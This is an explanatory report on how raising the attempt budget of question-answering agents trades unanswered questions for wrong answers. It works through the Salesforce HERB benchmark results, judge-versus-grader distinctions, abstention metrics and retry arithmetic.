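# Retry limits in question-answering agents: how more attempts trade unanswered questions for wrong answers

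## What happens when an agent gets several attempts at a question?

A question-answering agent is a program in which a language model runs its own search for information. The model writes out some reasoning, picks a tool, such as a document search or a staff directory look-up, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it writes a response. The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a different first search leads to different documents. Developers therefore often let the agent try again.

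An attempt is one complete run of the agent on a question, from the first reasoning step to the final response. The attempt budget is the largest number of attempts the system allows per question. A larger budget gives the agent more chances to find the answer, so fewer questions go unanswered. It also gives the agent more chances to return a wrong answer, and this risk is greatest when the available material doesn't contain the right one.

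### The loop

Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce AI Research describe a simple version of the loop in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*. They simulated a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 documents, messages and other records, and wrote questions about it, partly to compare budgets of 1 to 20 attempts. Their agent follows ReAct, a common pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It has one tool for searching free text and eight for looking up facts about employees, customers, code changes and links.

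After the agent responds, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the response contains a valid answer. If it does, the system returns the answer and stops. If not, the agent makes another full attempt. If the judge has accepted nothing when the attempts run out, the question goes to a simpler system that retrieves passages without an agent to direct the search. Other designs abstain instead, as the agent in *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) does after its last permitted retry.

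Systems differ in what they tell the agent about a rejection. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, had small models extract figures from company filings and gave them one retry, with a message that named the failed check but never the answer. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) compares a message that identifies the violated rule with a bare request to check again; in both conditions the agent resumes its earlier conversation. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Define outcomes*, describes a similar process in a commercial product, where a separate model checks the agent's work against written criteria and explains what failed, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. An agent that keeps its earlier work is revising more than starting over, so results from such systems apply only roughly to agents that start each attempt from scratch.

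In an invented example modelled on one of the Salesforce questions, an employee asks an agent for the ID numbers of everyone who reviewed the requirements document for a product called Lantern. The agent can make up to five attempts.

On the first attempt, the agent searches the document store and finds the requirements document, which names only its author. It responds that it found no reviewers. The judge decides this isn't an answer and orders another attempt. On the second attempt, the agent searches the chat messages, finds a thread in which Tom Okafor suggests changes to the document, and responds with his name. The employee asked for ID numbers, so the judge rejects that too. On the third attempt, the agent finds the same thread, opens a meeting transcript in which Mei Lin comments on "the document", looks both people up in the staff directory, and responds with two ID numbers. The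 judge accepts, and the system returns the answer with two attempts unused.

That answer may still be wrong. Suppose the meeting had two documents on its agenda and Mei Lin was talking about the other one. The response has the right form and cites real evidence, but the judge has let through a wrong answer, called a false acceptance. Choubey and colleagues planted traps like this. In one of their simulated projects, an employee circulates a system design document for comment while the requirements document is still under review.

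### Judge and grader

Detecting a false acceptance requires knowing the true answer. In an experiment, a model or program called the grader scores the final answers afterwards against the true ones, and the agent never sees the scores. In the Salesforce study, the grader is the language model GPT-4o, which is given the true answer. It rates answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 100. For other questions, it extracts the names, ID numbers or links from the answer, and a formula compares them with the correct list.

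In Nandula's study, a program inside the loop checks that the response has the right format, cites a page that the model received, quotes that page word for word, and gives a number that appears in the quotation. The program has no access to the answer key, which is used only later to grade the response. One of the models had to find Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line but took the figure from the wrong column, and this wrong answer passed every check.

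The distinction between judge and grader affects what an experiment on attempt budgets can show. A judge that could consult the answer key would never accept a wrong answer, so extra attempts would seem to have almost no downside. Terminology varies. The *Define outcomes* documentation calls the model inside the loop a "grader", while Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluations uses "grader" for logic that scores an agent's performance and "trial" for an attempt. In this report, "judge" means the model inside the loop and "grader" means whatever scores the agent from outside it.

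### Other things that go by the name of retrying

In software engineering, "retry" usually means sending a failed request again. LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes rules that rerun a step after a timeout or a server error. These rules don't check the content of an answer, so a wrong answer that arrives without a technical error triggers no retry.

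Letting the agent search for longer within one attempt is also different from giving it more attempts. The Salesforce agent could make at most 20 tool calls per attempt, because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. The largest attempt budget was also 20, so a single question could in principle use 400 tool calls, but none of the 50 runs that Choubey and colleagues examined by hand used more than four. The agent decides when it has seen enough to end an attempt, and the judge then decides whether another is needed. Some systems apply the same scheme on a smaller scale. *LATTS* (2025) caps the number of tries at each step in a chain of reasoning and has a fallback for steps where every try fails.

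Another way to use several attempts is voting, in which a system draws many answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Suppose an agent would respond "not found" on nineteen runs out of twenty and name a person on the remaining one. A vote counts all twenty runs and returns "not found". A retry loop with a budget of twenty, and a judge that counts "not found" as a failure, discards the "not found" runs and continues until the name turns up, then returns the name if the judge accepts it. Voting can also fail, since a model can repeat the same memorised mistake on every run. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) therefore treats agreement between samples from one model as weaker evidence than agreement with a well-sourced outside record.

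### Right, wrong and abstained

The user ends up with a right answer, a wrong answer, or an abstention, which is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or "not found". Studies differ in how they classify abstentions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five language models, once in full and once with a key piece of information removed. Their raters at first marked many replies that asked for the missing information as incorrect, but the group later reclassified 247 such replies and refusals as abstentions. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* counts a retry that ends in an abstention as wrong. That rule is defensible for measuring repairs, but it hides whether the system declined to answer or gave a wrong answer.

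A hedged answer, such as "I think it was Tom Okafor", still counts as an answer rather than an abstention, and it is right or wrong like any other. Writing about false answers often calls them "confident", which suggests that somebody measured the model's certainty, but usually nobody has. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, but only 2.1% contained an emphatic word such as "definitely", so most were plain statements. The wording was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. Nandula uses "confident-wrong" for a wrong value that passed the automatic checks, although the models in that study reported no confidence. It is safer to read "confident" as "stated without a hedge" unless an author gives some other measure.

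With the outcomes counted, the arithmetic is short. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions, so that the number of questions is N = C + W + A. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, sets out the measures in this notation:

coverage = (C + W) / N

error rate among answers = W / (C + W)

wrong answers as a share of all questions = W / N

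Coverage is the share of questions that receive a definite answer, right or wrong. The error rate among answers, known in the technical literature as "selective risk", is undefined for a system that always abstains, because the formula then divides by zero. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the third measure, the share of all questions answered wrongly. This is why Huang warns that a lower share may only mean that a system answers less often.

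The table shows invented results for one agent on 100 questions, all of which have an answer in the material.

| Attempt budget | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 68 | 13 | 19 | 81% | 16.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 94% | 23.4% | 22% |

With three attempts instead of one, the agent gets 18 more questions right, and the error rate among its answers falls slightly. But users also receive 13 wrong answers instead of 10, which a developer who looks only at the error rate would miss. Going from three attempts to ten adds four right answers and nine wrong ones. Anyone who counts only the right answers would still see an improvement each time the limit is raised.

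Real systems can differ just as sharply. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, though neither result comes from a retry loop. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini got slightly more questions right, 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

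Which measure matters most depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue that in science an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion, and they aim for the lowest error rate among answers at a chosen level of coverage. For someone who checks every answer, a missing answer may be a greater nuisance than a wrong one.

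### Questions that have no answer

All of this assumes that an answer exists. A question is unanswerable when the available material does not contain its answer, and the correct response is then to abstain. Suppose the employee had asked who reviewed the requirements document for a product that never had a review. The agent's first response in the Lantern example, that it found no reviewers, would then have been correct, but a judge that accepts only names would have sent the agent back to look for some.

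Choubey and colleagues made 699 unanswerable questions by pairing ordinary questions with simulated projects that lack the evidence to answer them. One is a request for links to demonstrations of competitors' products, in a project where nobody discussed competitors. The researchers also made 815 answerable questions. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as a hallucinated answer, as does a wrong or unsupported answer to an answerable one.

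Every definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so the error rate among answers is 100% whether a system invents one answer or hundreds. The useful measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. That share is not enough by itself, because a system can raise it by lacking the information it needs to answer any question. When the Salesforce group ran GPT-4o with no access to the company's records, it scored 88.7% on the unanswerable questions and averaged 4.55 out of 100 on the others.

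Pooling answerable and unanswerable questions makes accuracy harder to interpret. On the Salesforce set, a system that declined every question would score 46%, because 699 of the 1,514 questions are unanswerable. If extra attempts turned ten abstentions on answerable questions into right answers, and ten correct abstentions on unanswerable questions into invented answers, pooled accuracy would stay the same, though ten users would now have false information. Nandula therefore leaves invented answers to unanswerable questions out of the "confident-wrong" count and reports them separately. Across ten models, 73 of 1,250 responses to such questions gave a made-up figure that passed every check. Choubey and colleagues also give unanswerable questions their own column.

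## What did the experiment with 1, 5, 10 and 20 attempts find?

The Salesforce paper is mainly about the test set, but a half-page comparison in its appendix directly measures how allowing more attempts affects results on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The column for unanswerable questions is easy to misread.

### The set-up

Choubey and colleagues call their test set HERB, for Heterogeneous Enterprise RAG Benchmark. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches passages from a collection and a language model uses them to write its answer. Of HERB's 39,190 records, 33,632 are chat messages. The others include 3,562 code changes, 400 documents, 321 meeting transcripts, and entries for employees and customers.

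The researchers wrote 41 question templates by hand, then had language models simulate planning, development and support work on 30 products so that the records would contain evidence for the answers. They therefore knew which records held each answer. Of the 815 answerable questions, 260 ask about people, 238 about content (such as features that a team discussed but never built), 187 about artifacts such as links to code changes, and 130 about customers. The 699 unanswerable questions come from the same templates.

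The agent runs on GPT-4o and follows the ReAct pattern, which *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes as a cycle of thinking, acting and observing. It can make up to 20 tool calls per attempt. Its text-search tool is a hybrid retriever, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning and by shared keywords. The fallback runs one search with the same retriever, and GPT-4o answers from the results. All four conditions, including the single-attempt one, have the judge and the fallback, so they differ only in how many times the agent may start again before the fallback is used.

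### Scores on the answerable questions

| Score | 1 attempt | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 32.22 | 34.05 | 34.43 | 33.21 |
| People | 23.45 | 28.26 | 28.19 | 28.83 |
| Customer | 41.35 | 45.33 | 45.60 | 46.41 |
| Artifact | 34.81 | 39.32 | 40.34 | 40.71 |
| Average of the four | 32.96 | 36.74 | 37.14 | 37.29 |
| Column headed "Unan." in the paper | 23.03 | 20.60 | 20.03 | 19.17 |

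Allowing 20 attempts instead of 1 raises the average by 4.33 points. The first 5 attempts account for 3.78 of those points, the next 5 add 0.40, and the last 10 add 0.15. This average gives each of the four question types equal weight, although there are twice as many questions about people as about customers. If every question counts equally, the averages for 1, 5, 10 and 20 attempts are 31.5, 35.2, 35.6 and 35.6, which shows no gain after 10 attempts to one decimal place.

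Scores on customer and artifact questions rose consistently with more attempts. The people score fell by 0.07 between five and ten attempts, which is too little to matter. The content score fell by 1.22 between ten and twenty attempts, ending less than a point above its score with one attempt. It is an exception to the claim by Choubey and colleagues that a larger budget "consistently improves performance across all query types".

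The fallback to the hybrid retriever may have contributed to that drop. On content questions, the retriever alone scored 34.87, higher than the agent at any budget. With more attempts, the agent uses the fallback less often, so a late answer from the agent may sometimes replace a better one from the retriever. On customer questions, the retriever alone scored zero, so the gains there almost certainly come from the agent.

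For three of the four question types, the score is F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent returned. The fourth type isn't scored by plain accuracy either. Suppose four people reviewed a document and the agent names three people, two of them correctly. Two thirds of its list is right and it found half of the reviewers, so its F1 is 0.57, or 57 points. An agent that names three wrong people scores zero, and so does one that says it found nobody. F1 therefore doesn't distinguish a completely wrong answer from an abstention, though users may care a great deal about the difference.

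GPT-4o rates answers to content questions from 1 to 100. When GPT-4o itself answered without access to the records, it still scored 18.19 on these questions, but zero on the other three types. The average in the table combines these ratings with F1 scores, so a rise from 32.96 to 37.29 doesn't mean that the agent answered another 4.33% of the questions correctly.

### What the "Unan." figures measure

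In the appendix, Choubey and colleagues write that "the percentage of unanswered questions" drops from 23.03% to 19.17%. In the next sentence, they warn of a greater risk of hallucinated answers. That risk doesn't follow from the drop alone, which by itself sounds like a second benefit.

The main results table also has an "Unan." column, and the surrounding text describes its figures as the share of unanswerable questions that each system correctly identified. The GPT-4o agent's row in that table is identical to the single-attempt row in the appendix, including the 23.03, so the appendix column measures the same thing.

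The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. The four percentages correspond to 161, 144, 140 and 134 of the 699 unanswerable questions. No whole number of questions out of 815, or out of all 1,514, rounds to any of the four. A percentage picked at random would match a whole number out of 699 only about one time in fourteen, so four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. "Unanswered" in the appendix must be a slip for "unanswerable", and it remains in the version Choubey and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

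With twenty attempts instead of one, the agent correctly abstained on 27 fewer unanswerable questions, probably because the loop treats "not found" as a failure and makes the agent try again. If every other response was a definite answer, the number of invented answers rose from 538 (about 77% of the unanswerable questions) to 565 (81%), so most of them already occurred with a single attempt.

Seventeen of the 27 abstentions disappeared between one attempt and five, and the other ten between five and twenty. If a score of 100 counts as one fully right answer, going from one attempt to five added about 30 right answers and lost 17 correct abstentions. Going from five to twenty added about three and a half right answers and lost ten correct abstentions. This conversion is rough because the scores include partial credit and ratings, but the later attempts clearly added far fewer right answers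 for each correct abstention lost.

The misread sentence seems to describe the coverage of answerable questions, but the appendix has no figure for that. The published results don't include how many of the 815 received a definite answer at each budget, or how many of those answers were wrong. The average may have risen because abstentions turned into right answers, because incomplete lists became more complete, or both. It could also have risen while the number of wrong answers to answerable questions grew.

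### How firm the numbers are

The experiment used one model, and its results have no error bars. A standard test that treats 161 and 134 as results from two separate groups of 699 questions gives a p-value of about 0.08. This means that if the budget made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff for statistical significance of 5 in 100.

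This test is too crude, though, because the same questions appear at every budget. A paired test would look only at the questions whose outcome changed. Its result would be statistically significant at the usual threshold if fewer than about 190 of the 699 questions changed in either direction. That is quite possible, but the paper doesn't report outcomes for individual questions. Correct abstentions also fall at every step, as expected if the effect is real. The direction of the effect therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

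The 1.22-point fall in the content score is harder to interpret because it could be due to chance. In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) ran other agents three times each on the same 238 content questions. For an agent that searched the files directly, the standard deviation between runs was 0.59 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.37 with GPT-5.6 Luna. If the GPT-4o agent's scores varied about as much, the fall would be somewhat larger than the usual difference between two runs.

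Choubey and colleagues don't report several other quantities that would help explain the results. They don't say how often the judge accepted or rejected a response, or how many of its acceptances were false. They also don't say how many questions reached the fallback at each budget, so readers can't separate the agent's own mistakes from the retriever's. They omit the average number of attempts, so it's unclear how much computation each budget used. With a budget of twenty, a typical question might take two attempts or fifteen. They didn't measure the agent's confidence either, so the experiment can't show that extra attempts produce more *confident* wrong answers.

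Each attempt was also rather shallow. The researchers read 50 of the agent's runs and found that it used only the text search in 21 of them and tended to rely on the first result it retrieved. Some of the benefit of a second or third attempt may therefore come from searches that a more thorough agent would have made the first time, so such an agent might gain less from retrying.

### Differences between models

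On the same test set, the attempt limit had a small effect compared with the choice of model. Choubey and colleagues ran their agent with eight models, allowing each one attempt.

| Model | Average score, answerable questions | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28.48 | 6.01% |
| GPT-4o | 32.96 | 23.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.02 | 23.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.95 | 34.33% |
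| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.32 | 40.06% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.74 | 41.06% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.02 | 57.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.41 | 63.66% |

The gap between o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 57.65 percentage points (403 questions), about fifteen times the 3.86 points (27 questions) that GPT-4o lost when its limit rose from one attempt to twenty.

A model can also score higher on answerable questions without inventing more answers. Llama 4 Maverick beat o4-mini on both measures. It scored about four points lower than GPT-4o on answerable questions, roughly the amount GPT-4o gained from nineteen extra attempts, but it correctly abstained on 239 more unanswerable ones. In 2025, a developer worried about invented answers would have had far more to gain from trying another model than from changing the attempt limit.

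GPT-4o's agent was also tested searching only the records of the product in question. With a single attempt, it averaged 43.41 and recognised 29.33% of the unanswerable questions, better on both measures than the agent with twenty attempts and the full collection. When GPT-4o received all of the product's records at once, without searching, it averaged 38.84 and recognised 59.94%. Both conditions make the task easier because they leave only about 3% of the text, but they show that better access to the evidence can improve answers without the loss of correct abstentions that came with retrying.

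### No rerun on newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the attempt-budget comparison on any model from 2026. The closest work reuses parts of the experiment. Jeong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models on HERB's content questions. GPT-5.5 scored 62.31 when it searched the files directly, nearly double the original agent's 32.22, but with a reduced collection of 6,365 documents and a different grader. Their test had no unanswerable questions and didn't vary the number of attempts. Sutradhar and colleagues ran the same type of ReAct agent with GPT-5.4 on simulated company email, where all 100 questions had answers.

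Other workplace tests from 2026 do include unanswerable questions, and models still differ widely on them. In *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 48 of the 140 tasks require the agent to abstain and give the right reason, such as that the project never used the benchmark in the question. Across 33 combinations of model and agent software, success on these tasks ranged from 1.39% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 90.28% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), where models answer from a fixed number of retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall accuracy but got only 65.5% of the unanswerable questions right, compared with 87.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

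Newer models within a family are often much better at this. Running in the same software, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 20.83% of the SlackBench abstention tasks, Opus 4.7 on 60.42% and Opus 5.5 on 75.00%. Some failures have also become harder to classify. Li and colleagues found that GPT models often gave a specific answer and mentioned only at the end that it rested on a different premise from the question's. GPT-6 Astra did this on 25% of the abstention tasks. A judge that checks only for a definite answer could well accept such a response.

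We therefore can't assume that current systems would also lose 27 correct abstentions. GPT-4o had only 161 to lose. A model that recognises nine in ten unanswerable questions on its first attempt has far more, and could lose many more of them if a judge kept rejecting "not found". Such a model might instead give the same correct response on every attempt, and a larger budget would then mostly waste time. Finding out which happens would require running the four budgets again.

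## Why do extra attempts add wrong answers as well as right ones?

Each time the agent retries an unanswered question, the judge may accept a right answer or a wrong one. More attempts therefore lead to more accepted wrong answers, unless the judge rejects every wrong answer. Answers accepted late also tend to be worse than those accepted early, and the reason is less obvious, since neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

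### One question

Let a be the chance that a single attempt produces an accepted right answer, and b the chance that it produces an accepted wrong one. Both depend on the agent and the judge. Suppose an agent gives the right answer on 40% of its attempts, a wrong answer on 50%, and "not found" on 10%. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 20% of the wrong ones and none of the "not found" responses. Then a = 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and b = 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the chance that an attempt produces an accepted answer, right or wrong, is s = a + b = 0.46.

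Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that one failure on this question tells us nothing about the next try. For the judge to accept a right answer on attempt k, it must first have rejected k − 1 responses, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). Adding up a(1 − s)^(k − 1) over the first N attempts, and doing the same with b, gives three shares:

right = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

wrong = (b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

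unanswered = (1 − s)^N

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the first of these as a special case of a formula that also covers mixtures of models. The share of right answers cannot exceed a/s, however many attempts the system makes.

In the example, one attempt gives 36% right, 10% wrong and 54% unanswered. Five attempts give 75%, 21% and 5%. The chances of a right answer and a wrong answer both roughly double, because the same bracket multiplies them. The error rate among answers is b/s, or 22%, whatever the budget. If all questions were like this one, a larger budget would produce more answers with the same error rate.

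For an unanswerable question, a = 0, and the chance that the judge accepts an invented answer within N attempts is 1 − (1 − b)^N. Over many attempts, this chance becomes large even when b is small. If the judge accepts an invented answer on 5% of attempts, it will accept one for 64% of such questions within twenty attempts.

### A thousand questions

Real workloads mix different kinds of questions. The invented set used here has 600 easy questions, 300 hard ones and 100 unanswerable ones. Each group of three numbers below gives how many questions were answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered, rounded to whole numbers.

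| Questions | a | b | 1 attempt | Up to 5 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 0.70 | 0.05 | 420 / 30 / 150 | 559 / 40 / 1 | 560 / 40 / 0 |
| 300 hard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 30 / 30 / 240 | 101 / 101 / 98 | 148 / 148 / 3 |
| 100 unanswerable | 0 | 0.15 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0 / 56 / 44 | 0 / 96 / 4 |
| All 1,000 | | | 450 / 75 / 475 | 660 / 196 / 143 | 708 / 284 / 7 |

Within each row, the error rate among answers stays fixed, as the formula implies, at 7% for the easy questions, 50% for the hard ones and 100% for the unanswerable ones. For the whole set, it rises from 14% with one attempt to 23% with five and 29% with twenty, only because the mix of answered questions changes. The easy questions are answered almost at once, so later attempts go mostly to the hard and unanswerable ones.

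| Attempt | Questions still open | Easy ones among them | Accepted right | Accepted wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60% | 450 | 75 | 86% |
| 2 | 475 | 32% | 129 | 44 | 74% |
| 3 | 302 | 12% | 45 | 32 | 59% |
| 4 | 224 | 4% | 22 | 25 | 47% |
| 5 | 177 | 1% | 14 | 20 | 41% |

From the fourth attempt on, the loop adds more wrong answers than right ones. By the twentieth, only 28% of newly accepted answers are right.

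Pooled accuracy hides much of this. If the system abstains whenever the attempts run out, right answers and correct abstentions together total 535 with one attempt, 705 with five and 712 with twenty. Between five and twenty attempts, the total rises only slightly, but there are 48 more right answers, 40 fewer correct abstentions and 88 more wrong answers.

The error rate rises here because the questions that take longest to settle are also the ones on which accepted answers are least reliable. With a different mix of questions, it can fall. For example, a workload might contain 100 questions with a tempting wrong answer that the agent finds quickly (a = 0.5, b = 0.4), and 100 obscure ones on which it usually finds nothing but never accepts a wrong answer (a = 0.1, b = 0). With one attempt, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. With twenty, 24% are, because the agent settles most of the tempting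 questions on the first attempt and most of the later answers come from the obscure ones. Finding out which pattern a given workload follows requires measuring it.

### What each rejection reveals

Each rejection makes it less likely that the question is easy. A question drawn at random from the thousand is probably easy, but one that has had four answers rejected almost certainly isn't.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies this reasoning to a model of programming tasks with two levels of difficulty. Attempts at hard tasks are rejected more often, so hard tasks make up a growing share of those still being retried. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, the paper classes 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The judge accepts every right program and a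 quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 84% are right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. This share falls faster than in the thousand-question example, even though every task has a solution.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, replace the two levels with a continuous range. They assume that a question's success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that the judge accepts every right answer, and that it accepts any wrong answer with the same probability, here called f. Under these assumptions they prove that an answer which first passes on attempt N is more likely to be wrong the larger N is. Working out their integral gives a simple expression for that probability:

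chance that the accepted answer is wrong = fN / (1 + fN)

For a judge that lets through one wrong answer in ten, this is 9% on the first attempt, 33% on the fifth, 50% on the tenth and 67% on the twentieth. The odds of a wrong answer are proportional to the attempt number, so halving f lets the system make twice as many attempts before it reaches the same odds.

The even spread of difficulty is a simplifying assumption, and real tasks can look quite different. Stroebl and colleagues found that difficulty on their programming tasks was strongly bimodal, with most tasks either nearly always solved or rarely solved. That makes the decline steep at first, as the easy tasks are solved, and then flat once only hard ones are left.

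### When attempts resemble one another

So far we have treated the attempts on any one question as independent. Across a whole set of questions they still look correlated, because some questions are harder than others. A failure on the first attempt suggests that the question is hard, so a failure on the second is more likely.

Ignoring differences in difficulty between problems leads to large forecasting errors. Iyengar analysed 10,000 answers per problem that other researchers had collected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems. The model's average success rate across the problems was 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured success rate is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

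Adding a second model helps less than expected because models get stuck on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and both failed on 38 problems more than 95% of the time. Mixing the two increased the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent.

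Attempts can also repeat one another for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. An agent that runs nearly the same search each time gets the same documents and makes the same mistake. If every attempt copies the first, a larger budget has no effect, and the thousand questions stay at 450 right, 75 wrong and 475 unanswered.

The number of accepted inventions after several attempts depends on how the chance of producing one is spread across the 100 unanswerable questions. In the table, each question has a 15% chance per attempt, and the total rises from 15 with one attempt to 56 with five and 96 with twenty. Suppose instead that half of the questions have a 30% chance and the other half have none, perhaps because only half have a decoy document nearby. The total then reaches 42 with five attempts and 50 with twenty. If 15 questions always produce an invention and 85 never do, the total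 stays at 15. All three cases produce 15 inventions on the first attempt, so a developer who has tested only one attempt can't tell them apart.

Correlation between attempts therefore limits both the harm and the benefit of extra attempts. The Salesforce agent lost only 27 of its 161 correct abstentions over nineteen extra attempts. This suggests that its attempts on unanswerable questions were substantially correlated, unless the judge accepted some "not found" responses or the fallback supplied the abstentions.

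The judge's randomness has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent returns the same wrong answer on every attempt, and the judge, whose verdicts vary from run to run, accepts it 15% of the time. Over twenty attempts, the answer has a 96% chance of being accepted at least once. A larger retry budget therefore makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted even when the agent's attempts are perfectly correlated. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer doesn't have this problem.

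Feedback also breaks the assumption of independence, so the formulas above don't cover its effects. If the judge explains what was wrong, the next attempt may be better, and a rises. But a message such as "this does not name anyone" can push an agent that correctly found nobody to name somebody, and then b rises.

### Exact results on capped retries

Two theoretical papers from October 2026 derive the same arithmetic for long tasks, where a system has to get many steps right in a row. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that checks each attempt at a step and keeps the first result that passes. If a step runs out of retries, the whole task stops. They prove that, for a fixed starting point, the error rate among accepted results doesn't depend on the number of retries allowed. A developer can lower it only by changing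 how the system generates or checks results.

They also give the total chance that a step fails, either because nothing passed or because something wrong did. In the notation used here, it is:

failure = (1 − s)^N + (b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the first term (unanswered questions) shrinks and the second (wrong answers) grows, but their sum can only shrink. In the one-question example, the sum drops from 64% with one attempt to 25% with five. Anyone who counts an unanswered question and a wrong answer as equally bad will therefore see steady improvement with more attempts and miss the increase in wrong answers.

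If a wrong result can't be corrected once it is accepted, a task of 100 steps can reach 95% reliability only if fewer than about 0.05% of accepted results are wrong, no matter how many retries each step gets. For a task of three steps, such as finding a document, identifying its reviewers and looking up their ID numbers, the limit is 1.7%. Systems that can notice and repair earlier errors may do better. Liu and colleagues also caution that feedback between retries and a fallback after the last one need separate analysis. Their experiments use a different procedure, so they don't test the theorem.

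In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of an imperfect judge from the agent's error rate and the rates at which the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. With unlimited retries, the accepted answer is wrong with probability b/s, as before. They then cap the number of attempts and have the system return the last answer if the judge rejects them all.

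That rule reverses the effect of extra attempts. Suppose the agent always gives a definite answer to a hard question and is right 20% of the time. The judge accepts half of the right answers and an eighth of the wrong ones, so a and b are both 0.10, as for the hard questions in the table. If the system must return its last answer, the user receives a wrong one 80% of the time with one attempt, 62% with five and 50% with twenty. If it abstains instead, those figures are 10%, 34% and 49%. The first rate falls towards b/s, which is 50% here, while the second rises towards it. With one attempt, the forced system returns the agent's answer even if the judge rejects it, so retries give the judge a chance to screen out wrong answers. The abstaining system returns only answers the judge accepts, so each retry adds another chance of accepting a wrong one.

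The claim that more attempts mean more wrong answers therefore applies to agents that would otherwise leave the question unanswered. If an agent would otherwise give a worse answer, extra attempts can reduce the number of wrong answers.

The formula of Zhao and colleagues also applies when an answer must pass several independent checks. Each additional check multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by the same factor, which is the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by its acceptance rate for right ones. Two lenient checks could then reduce those odds as much as one strict check, but they would reject more right answers and need more attempts.

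Real judges' errors are far from independent. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently at that rate. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed the final success rate on MATH-500 by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The same change added between 1.2 and 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so extra checks help on some material.

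In some of their tests, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a current model, carry out chains of sixteen arithmetic steps, all of the same form but with different numbers. Its error rate still varied so sharply from step to step that a single rate couldn't describe the data. Difficulty evidently varies even for current models and even among problems of the same form.

### The prediction tested on code

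Programming offers a clean test because one program can serve as the judge and a stricter one as the grader. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, with the few tests that come with each task as the judge. The grader was HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also drops the decimal part of each number passes the original tests, which contain only whole numbers, but fails the HumanEval+ tests.

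The researchers collected 200 programs per task from each model. They then drew programs in random order until one passed the weaker tests or the budget ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times for every budget up to 200 programs. A correct program earned one point and an unsolved task earned nothing. They deducted between zero and eight points for a wrong program that passed, depending on the scenario.

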